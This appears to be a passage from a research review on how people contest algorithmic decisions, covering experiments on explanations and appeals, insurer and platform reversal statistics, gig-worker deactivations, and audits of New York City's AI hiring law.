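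Both appeals improved the ratings, but every average stayed below zero, meaning that participants on the whole thought Kim had little voice or influence even with an appeal. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Still, it fits the voice effect rather well, because the appeals raised people's sense of being heard more than their sense of influence.

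Participants rated the two appeals about equally fair, although the appeals would correct different mistakes. If a score doesn't account for an applicant's housing voucher, a new human reviewer who sees only the original information will probably miss it too. If the system has her information but weighs it badly, sending more information to the same system may not help. She would need to know what went wrong to choose between the appeals, and fairness ratings don't show which one would have helped her.

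The study also tested an assumption behind much of the law, that explanations matter because they let people contest decisions. Participants didn't rate an appeal as fairer when Kim also had an explanation to base it on, as they should have if they had reasoned this way. The data were about 13 times as likely if explanations and appeals had no joint effect on fairness ratings as if they had one. This doesn't refute the legal argument, because nobody in the study had to write an appeal. People who only read about a right to appeal may not notice that it is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision.

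### Whether a human in the process helps

It seems odd that human oversight had no effect, given how many people say they want a human involved. In the loan experiment, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement in their written comments, whether or not their version already included some. Perhaps the employee's role was too small to change anyone's mind, since they stepped in only when the computer was unsure. Another 47 people said leaving humans out had the advantage of speed. There were also signs that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased, so its benefits and drawbacks may have cancelled out.

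A later experiment found more support for human involvement. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that was looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a combination of humans and AI as more capable and more benevolent than AI alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to think the process was fair. The researchers conclude that human involvement may make the process seem fairer by improving people's opinions of the decision-maker. The link between those opinions and perceived fairness is less certain, because the researchers could randomly assign the type of decision-maker but not what people thought of it. It made no clear difference whether the system followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities,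 or whether its data were public.

Seeming capable does little for a rejected applicant if the human reviewer doesn't look for mistakes. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had participants play a lender who received an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared to be purely financial, or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that they didn't want to know about the discrimination.

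Chan's participants were lenders, but the result matters for anyone who relies on a human reviewer. An explanation can help a borrower who never sees it, if it leads the reviewer to correct a biased decision. But a bank that pays reviewers according to loan performance may give them a reason not to read the explanation. The study is more convincing on this point than a survey about whether reviewers ought to consider bias, because it measured what people did when money was at stake.

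### Explanations that say nothing

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when the person claimed to be in a rush. For 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% when the person claimed to be in a rush. People seem to have listened more carefully when the favour was bigger.

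Researchers call such explanations placebic, after placebo pills. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared them with useful explanations in a task with right answers. Their 189 participants tried to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming US Social Security pensions. In a practice round, one group got no explanations of the correct answers. A second got useful ones, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A third got placebic ones, such as that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then took a test without help.

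People who had received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years per choice, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had received none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was clear. The advantage of useful explanations over none was clear in the bonuses people earned but not quite in their average error. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a company that judged its explanations by a satisfaction survey could keep useless ones.

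But empty explanations don't always make people more satisfied or trusting. In this study, people who got them were no more satisfied with the practice round than people who got nothing. Shymanski and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, empty explanations increased trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In two others, they helped when people thought a human had made the decision but not when they thought a machine had.

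Accurate but irrelevant information may be a bigger problem. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam (the licensing test for US lawyers) and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, along with the model's predictions. One group saw only basic information, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. All of the information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

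People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75%. They also trusted it more than the group with basic information. In the basic-information group, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing. The extra information didn't significantly change ratings of the model's overall bias or ethics, so the evidence is stronger for effects on trust and agreement than on perceived fairness in general.

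These participants judged other people's cases and had eight to compare. A rejected candidate would normally see only her own, which would make the pattern much harder to find, but she would also have more reason to look for a fault than someone paid by the hour. We therefore can't estimate from this study how many real candidates would be misled. It does show that checking an explanation for false statements isn't enough.

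People do react when an explanation openly admits discrimination. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 200 participants judged a hiring decision. Those who read a discriminatory explanation thought the decision much less fair than those who read an explanation based on the applicant's experience or no explanation (partial eta squared = 0.33). But the researchers note that real employers wouldn't give such an explanation, because it would expose them to legal action. The openly sexist letter is an easy test, and the charts in the bar exam study are closer to what a careful company might send.

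It also matters whether people read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants decided very quickly and missed an attention test inside the explanations, though the researchers concede that they hid it too well. Participants still improved, from 65.5% correct on their own to 72.3% with the AI's help. They were using the AI as an adviser, and someone who has just lost her benefits would presumably pay closer attention to the letter explaining why.

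An invented example shows why satisfaction is a poor guide to whether explanations help people challenge wrong decisions. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 100 people and rightly rejects another 100, and 40 from each group appeal if they get no explanation. A useful explanation helps people see whether they have a case, so 70 of the wrongly rejected appeal and only 10 of the rightly rejected. The total is still 80, so counting appeals would miss the benefit. A merely soothing explanation reduces appeals to 20 from each group. It might get excellent ratings, but it leaves 80 wrong rejections unchallenged, compared with 60 when people get no explanation.

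### What people say they would need

Interviews can't measure such effects, but they can show why an explanation that looks adequate is hard to use. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers. Each read a realistic but invented letter in which their own city said it had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental, warned of a fine of up to €21,750 and gave a number to call. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use as of January 2024.

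Participants also received an explanation of the decision that listed the factors that had raised their risk score. The biggest were the street code (+3.87) and the report being anonymous (+2.5). Participants in the loan experiment had rated this kind of explanation favourably, but it didn't satisfy people here. One participant, P16, asked whether the city was saying that the rental was illegal or only that it probably was, and added, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

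P16 had a point, because a list of factors explains why the system picked out an address, but someone accused of breaking a rule needs to know which rule and on what evidence. An owner with a licence could answer a specific accusation by sending a copy, but an owner who had never rented out the home would find that much harder to prove. Participants wanted to challenge the system itself mainly when they imagined this last situation, and some thought it unfair that they should have to correct the city's mistake.

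Technical knowledge affected what people could do with the information. Most participants who knew little about AI weren't interested in how the model worked, because they couldn't see how it would help them object. Those with some knowledge wanted to know about the data so they could ask about bias and privacy. Only people with experience of research or work on AI fairness thought they could use details of the model or its development. This supports giving everyone a short, specific reason and making the technical details available to experts who can help. Huang and Grote similarly argue, on theoretical grounds, that the information needed for a challenge is often too complex for counterfactual explanations to convey.

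Most participants wanted a human reviewer, preferably one who understood AI. Many also wanted an independent third party who had seen similar cases and could ask questions on their behalf. They thought a group could more realistically challenge the whole system, partly because its members could compare letters and find repeated errors. One participant said that a single letter wouldn't prompt an attack on the AI, but that a group of recipients might form a consortium and discredit it.

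People who had been through real denials gave similar answers. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises interviews with 44 applicants, staff and advisers involved in housing assistance in the north-eastern United States and rural South India. No algorithms were involved. Applicants needed to know why they had been turned down, but this was not enough, because some were afraid to object and others didn't know the law. Having a human reviewer didn't always help, because some applicants couldn't put their case in a way that officials found convincing, and in India officials might ignore them.

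People who challenged a decision could usually do so because a lawyer, social worker or charity worker helped write the appeal and pressed officials to reply. In the United States many applicants didn't know whom to call, while in rural India charity workers went from door to door. Some rules also prevented bad decisions. For instance, American applicants with criminal records could explain their circumstances before an official rejected them. Harvard CRCS suggests that an algorithm could likewise trigger a request for more information when a case is close to the threshold. This would help applicants just below the threshold, but not those the system had misjudged with high confidence.

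### Imagined losses and missing outcomes

Most of the experiments asked people to imagine a loss or to judge somebody else's. People tend to call a process fair when it gives them what they want, so the researchers in the loan study used Kim to reduce that effect. As a result, they measured the views of onlookers. Langer's photocopier experiment suggests that this could matter a great deal, since the empty reason stopped working when the request became more of a burden. Real applicants might be harder to placate than the experiments imply. They might also be too frightened or exhausted to appeal, as some of the housing applicants were, and a questionnaire about Kim would not detect either reaction.

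The samples leave out many of the people with most at stake. The loan study required very good English, and 60% of its participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Half the participants finished in under eight minutes. The holiday rental interviews lasted about an hour and included people with little knowledge of AI. However, the researchers recruited partly through their own institution and personal contacts, and every participant had a home to rent out. People who can't read a rejection letter, or don't have time to answer it, are unlikely to appear in either study.

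Participants in the loan study never learned whether the bank had been right to reject Kim, so a high rating could mean that they had recognised a good process or trusted a bad one. To tell these apart, researchers need cases with known answers, as in the pension experiment, and not just larger and more varied samples. They could take old decisions that independent reviewers had found to be right or wrong, give participants different explanations, and pay them for appealing against the wrong decisions while charging a small fee for each appeal. Better still, an agency could randomly vary the letters it sends to real applicants and have independent reviewers check a sample of all its rejections, including those that nobody challenged.

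## Appeal and reversal rates in deployed systems

Insurers, online platforms and regulators publish figures on millions of appeals. Unlike the volunteers in most experiments, the people who appealed had lost medical care, an account or a source of income. Few of these figures separate decisions made by software from those made by people, and they leave out everyone who didn't appeal.

### Denied care in American health insurance

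More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, are covered by private insurers through Medicare Advantage plans. These insurers usually require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorisation, before providing expensive care. In 2024 they decided nearly 53 million requests and denied 4.1 million in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or roughly 380,000.

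Insurers use AI to review requests but don't have to report where, so nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 4.1 million denials involved it. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans disclose how many requests they approve or deny using AI, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

Appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements with the insurer before anyone files a request. Insurers report only totals for each contract, so we can't tell whether poorer or sicker patients gave up more often.

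Even a successful appeal takes time. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation, by an average of five to six days. Many patients owe a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait.

In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the standard denials that people appealed, according to KFF averages weighted by membership. The 12% isn't directly comparable to the 7.7% denial rate for 2024, which is a share of all requests. The 2025 figures come from a new reporting scheme, in which insurers post percentages on their own websites and don't have to disclose the number of requests.

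Weighting denial rates by membership instead of by requests can noticeably change the average on its own. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. With equal membership, the two would together have denied 6.4% of their requests, but averaging by membership gives 8.5%. Both insurers issued about 13 denials per 100 members. The new scheme also lets insurers choose whether to post the number of appeals, so the posted percentages don't show how many people appealed. Insurers must still report that number to the government separately, but as of August 2026 researchers could get data only up to 2024.

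### How little a reversal rate proves

It is tempting to read the 80.7% as an error rate. Suppose that every reversal exposes a wrong denial and every failed appeal confirms a right one. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between

a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r).

In 2024, the insurers could have been wrong about anywhere from 9.3% (0.115 × 0.807) to 97.8% (1 − 0.115 × 0.193) of their denials. The width of this range is always 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher reversal rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

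If we also assume that people appeal mainly when they have a good case, then the denials nobody appealed were wrong no more often than the appealed ones, and the upper bound on the share of denials that were wrong falls to 80.7%. This assumption is plausible where doctors choose which denials are worth the paperwork of an appeal. It could fail if the patients with the strongest cases are often too ill to appeal.

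The inspector general of the US health department examined three kinds of post-hospital care. KFF reports the denial, appeal and success rates, and the last column shows the result of applying the formula to those rates.

| Where the patient would go | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
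| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

The ranges overlap so much that the nursing home decisions could just as well have been the most accurate of the three, even though they look far worse than the others on reversal rates alone.

Even the 9.3% is unreliable, because a reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. Sometimes the doctor left a document out of the original request and sends it with the appeal. In that case the insurer may have been right to refuse the first time, and the reversal is closer to recourse than to correction. Insurers can also have tactical reasons to grant an appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects one, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and being overruled there hurts the plan's public star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals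 may find it easier to grant the ones it gets.

Reversal rates elsewhere are consistent with this explanation. In 2025 insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which mostly serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither program automatically sends failed appeals to an outside reviewer. In traditional Medicare, where the government itself is the insurer, 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. Differences in patients and treatments could also explain some of the variation in these rates.

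### Checking people who never complained

Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen denials would narrow the range, because it would estimate the share that were wrong to within about 3 percentage points, however few people had appealed.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied disputes over credit reports and sent the results to Congress in 2012. Lenders and landlords use scores based on these reports, though the reports themselves aren't AI decisions. The Commission recruited 1,001 people from a random sample of consumers, and each reviewed their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a trained helper. People who found a possible error that might affect their credit then disputed it in the usual way.

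Of the 1,001 people, 262 found such an error and disputed it, and the bureaus changed the reports of 206 of them (79%), almost the same success rate as in Medicare Advantage. But because the study also included people who had nothing to dispute, the Commission could estimate that about 21% of all consumers had an error that a bureau corrected. For about 5% of consumers, the correction raised their credit score enough to move them into a better risk category, which can get them a cheaper loan.

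The study tested only whether facts were right, so it would have missed a score that ignored Mary Louis's voucher. Another limit is that the bureaus and lenders themselves decided whether to make the changes. When the Commission followed up in 2015 with 121 people whose disputes were unresolved, 84 still believed that their reports were wrong.

Later work on credit reports has mostly produced weaker evidence. In 2024 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44% said they had found a mistake. Nobody confirmed the mistakes, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer.

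For a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general took a random sample of about 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coverage experts reviewed the files and found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The reversal rate on appeal that year was much higher, at more than 80%, but people appealed only 7.5% of denials. Only about 6% of all denials were therefore reversed on appeal, roughly half the 13% found in the review.

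The 13% is the most useful number here, though it is old and comes from a single week. The inspector general's reviewers judged only whether a request met Medicare's rules, while an appeal can also succeed because of new evidence.

Some denials in the sample were wrong because insurers had applied stricter medical criteria than Medicare's own, and others because insurers had asked for documents they didn't need. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has forbidden Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare. But the denial rate rose slightly that year, and insurers still reversed more than eight in ten of the denials that people appealed.

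That reversal rate has stayed above 80% every year since 2019. If insurers were using lost appeals to fix their procedures, we would expect the rate to fall, although a better system could also discourage weak appeals, which would keep it high. Massachusetts made more progress by looking at whole categories of care. In 2025 it made insurers submit detailed data, and some of the data showed services with many requests and high approval rates. The state then banned prior authorisation for a range of in-network services, including physical therapy.

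### Lawsuits over denial algorithms

The best-known dispute about an algorithm in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used these estimates to end payment for nursing home care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith continue, without deciding what role the tool had played.

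The complaint against UnitedHealth puts the tool's error rate at 90% because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals had shown 0.18% of denials to be wrong, and the true share could be almost anything above that. The low appeal rate is the more damaging allegation because, if it is right, UnitedHealth could have used a very inaccurate tool and hardly noticed the cost of reversals.

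A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Automation may have contributed to the rise, but the company also changed other things in those years, and we can't tell from a denial rate which patients needed the care.

Software may have made a decision even if a doctor signed off on it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months using a matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program sped up payment for routine tests. If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors can't have read the files, so a patient's appeal would have been the first meaningful human review.

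### Appeals against social media moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove their post, suspend their account or make either harder to find. In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

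Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* examines the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed results decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision in 39.1% of them. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The average for all platforms doesn't mean much, because a seller whose product listing was removed has a very different case from someone who insulted a neighbour.

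Automation is central to moderation, but platforms describe it inconsistently. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the platforms' summary reports with the EU's public database of individual decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual, even though it recorded acting on the content the same day users posted it. Automation is clearest at TikTok, where 91% of database entries were fully automated.

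TikTok reported that its automated moderation was 97.6% precise, meaning that about 2.4% of the content its software acted against had broken no rule. But it also reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. Complaints alone therefore revealed more errors than the precision figure implies in total, even on the generous assumption that every unchallenged decision was right.

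This comparison is rough because some complaints come from people who reported a post that TikTok then left up, some concern decisions from an earlier period, and the precision figure covers only automated moderation. The total is also uncertain, because TikTok entered only 169 million such actions in the EU database. Still, complaints amounted to about 6% of the actions TikTok reported, so many errors may have gone unchallenged.

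Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes an estimate that covers all removals, not only those that people appeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines "enforcement precision" as the percentage of removals that were correct. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so Meta estimates that about one removal in eleven or twelve is wrong. All removals are the right population to measure, but Meta is assessing its own decisions.

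Instagram's figure had been just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so the system itself may have improved. Meta linked its progress in reducing mistakes to more targeted use of automation. It didn't credit appeals, although reversed decisions could have helped show where the software made mistakes.

Appealing can also carry a risk, because platforms may suspend people who keep filing baseless complaints. Maynard counted about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in half a year, during which YouTube decided about 7 million complaints. Some of those suspensions surely stopped spam, but a user who knows about them might hesitate to file a second complaint even with a good case.

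### When an outside body reviews the platform

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs them little or nothing because the platforms pay. Maynard found 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

Much of that success probably came from platforms failing to supply evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest dispute bodies, may rule for the user by default if a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026 it issued about 10,300 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Centre had seen the content.

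The 59% also combines different kinds of cases. Most of the reviewed cases came from people or campaign groups who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post, and they won 63% of the time. People whose own posts had been removed won 52% of the time, and people with suspended accounts won about 35%.

Suspended accounts rarely get an independent review. Platforms sent the material needed for one in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions. In some cases they told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied the details that the platforms had agreed were enough to locate it. If a platform really can't find the post behind a suspension, it presumably can't have reviewed its own decision properly either.

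A user who wins by default may still not get the account back, because platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to follow the rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, covers cases at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content in line with the body's view in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and under 7% of cases against Meta. Some of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms taking its rulings seriously. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's own system for challenging moderation decisions breaks EU law.

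In 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, the platform conceded after seeing the complaint, before any ruling. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Dispute bodies may therefore be useful partly because they get companies to reconsider. The process is still slow by the standards of social media. Decisions at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, by which time a news post has lost most of its audience and a shop may have lost two months of customers.

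Campaign groups have tried to use individual disputes to expose faults in the whole system. The Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes over posts that attacked Roma people, migrants and others, mostly in Slovak, and the Centre ruled against the platforms in 84% of those it reviewed. Many of the posts had got past automated filters, so disputes like these can show that a filter works badly in a small language. But of more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, the Centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the rulings still matter because regulators can use the patterns in them when they assess a platform's risks. So far, any change in the filters is less well documented than these patterns.

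### Suspended drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms publish much less about deactivation, though some information emerges in cases such as the Dutch fine against Uber. Most of the numbers come from surveys and campaign groups.

In a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) takes this as a sign of a high error rate. The survey improves on appeal records by including workers who hadn't appealed. But the sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The survey may also have missed workers who never got back onto a platform and left for other jobs, which would make reinstatement look more common than it is.

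Most of the deactivated workers in the survey said they received no explanation or a poor one, and almost all struggled to understand how to appeal. Human Rights Watch describes deactivation as an automated process and says appeals usually go to call centre staff with little authority to reverse a decision. The survey doesn't distinguish suspensions triggered by software from those that followed a customer's complaint.

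The reported success rate is much higher in New York, where the Independent Drivers Guild says its appeals process got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in a year, 90% of the cases it opened, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Uber couldn't confirm the number and said it might include drivers who had lost their accounts more than a year earlier. The Guild also chooses which cases to open. Some of its drivers had apparently lost their accounts over administrative problems with their vehicles. Reinstatement after fixing such a problem is recourse, and doesn't mean the platform was wrong to suspend the driver.

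Uber says that it resolves 99% of appeals within three days, but the labour research group WageIndicator reports that one Uber courier waited several months. He got his account back, but in the meantime he had worked overtime elsewhere for about 70% of his former income. These reports can both be true if most appeals are simple and resolved quickly, while the hard cases, where the facts are in dispute, go unanswered for months.

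Seattle has gone further than most cities in regulating how delivery platforms deactivate workers. Since January 2025, platforms there must have reasonable deactivation rules, warn workers before most deactivations, show them the supporting records and let them challenge the decision. Until June 2027, the city can enforce only some of the procedural duties, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. It can't yet decide whether a deactivation was justified.

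The Seattle Office of Labor Standards reported for 2025 that more than 30 workers got their accounts back immediately after the city opened an online portal for complaints. By March 2026, when a federal appeals court refused to block the law, 249 workers had asked the office for information. The quick reinstatements suggest that a question from an official was enough to make platforms reconsider some weak cases. Thirty is a small number for a whole city, but without the total number of deactivations, it is unclear what share of the mistakes were corrected. The city could calculate the appeal rate using the deactivation data that platforms must send it every quarter.

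The right to see records was hard to use without help. Working Washington, a workers' advocacy group, describes a DoorDash courier named Yelkal who wanted his delivery history to check the company's claim that he had completed too few orders. He got some of the documents only after weeks of pressure from the group and a complaint to the city. A courier who had to find other work right away might well have given up.

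### Appeals that AI helps to write

Patients can now use general chatbots, or specialised services such as Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance, to draft an appeal from a denial letter. Under the simple model of who appeals, more people should appeal if these tools reduce the effort enough.

The published figures don't yet show such an effect. In Medicare Advantage the appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, but fell to 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. The tools have improved a lot since then, so any effect may show up only in figures for 2025 and later. Doctors' offices also file many of the appeals, so software for patients might not change the total much.

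Appeals Centre Europe had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Over the same period, it began accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and campaign groups submitted cases in bulk. Either could explain the rise, even if AI played no part.

Success rates are a poor measure of these tools for the same reason they are a poor measure of insurers. A tool that wins 80% of its Medicare Advantage appeals does no better than the 2024 average. It could still do a lot of good by persuading more people to appeal instead of giving up, and its success rate might fall as it reached people with less clear-cut cases. To measure this benefit, an insurer or regulator could offer the tool to a random half of the people who receive denial letters, then compare how many in each half get the care.

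## Audits of whether deployers give the required notice and explanation

The patients, users and drivers in these appeal figures knew that they had lost something. But a job applicant screened out by software may get a form rejection or no reply, and has little reason to suspect the software. Researchers and officials have therefore checked whether people learn, before any appeal, that a system judged them and why it decided as it did.

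### Looking for notices in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Every year they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool, including which characteristics it assesses. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer needn't provide one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

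For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents in autumn 2023. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no job open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
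| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The law also allows employers to send notice only to people who apply, and the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent that way.

Even a determined applicant would have struggled to find what employers had posted. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average, and they confused the documents with privacy policies and diversity statements. Only three notices mentioned what kinds of data the tool used. The audit reports were mostly tables, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. A rejected applicant who found all the documents might learn how often the tool selected women, but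 not why it rejected her.

### Why a missing notice proves so little

The study can't show that 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover every use of a hiring tool. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers bought the same software, the law could cover only the one whose recruiters give the score more weight. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give it, and the law has no formal procedure for disputing an employer's decision about whether it is covered.

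An employer with no posted audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The students found audits from 14 of the 267 employers with New York jobs. Even if they missed none, the share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used a covered tool, to 100%, if only those 14 did.

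The researchers also had the consumer group Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* also describes this way of avoiding the audit. It changes how New Yorkers are judged, but not necessarily for the better, since nobody has to audit the recruiters who replace the tools.

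Some employers seem to have misread the law in their own favour. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many avoid it by claiming some human involvement (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). But even with a human involved, the law still applies if the AI tool's score counts for more than any other factor.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, and US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a low one is legal but may help someone sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a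 year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

The published results are consistent with employers withholding bad ones. Only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two areas before the students began, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

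A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. Still, only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, but not all such software scores candidates, so the gap between the two figures isn't a violation rate.

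Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which deleted the earlier results. An applicant who learned a year later that a tool had rejected her might find only the audit of the tool that replaced it. Many applicants had also not stated their race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools' impact ratios could often fall below 0.8 once these applicants are included.

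### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by waiting for complaints. The state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

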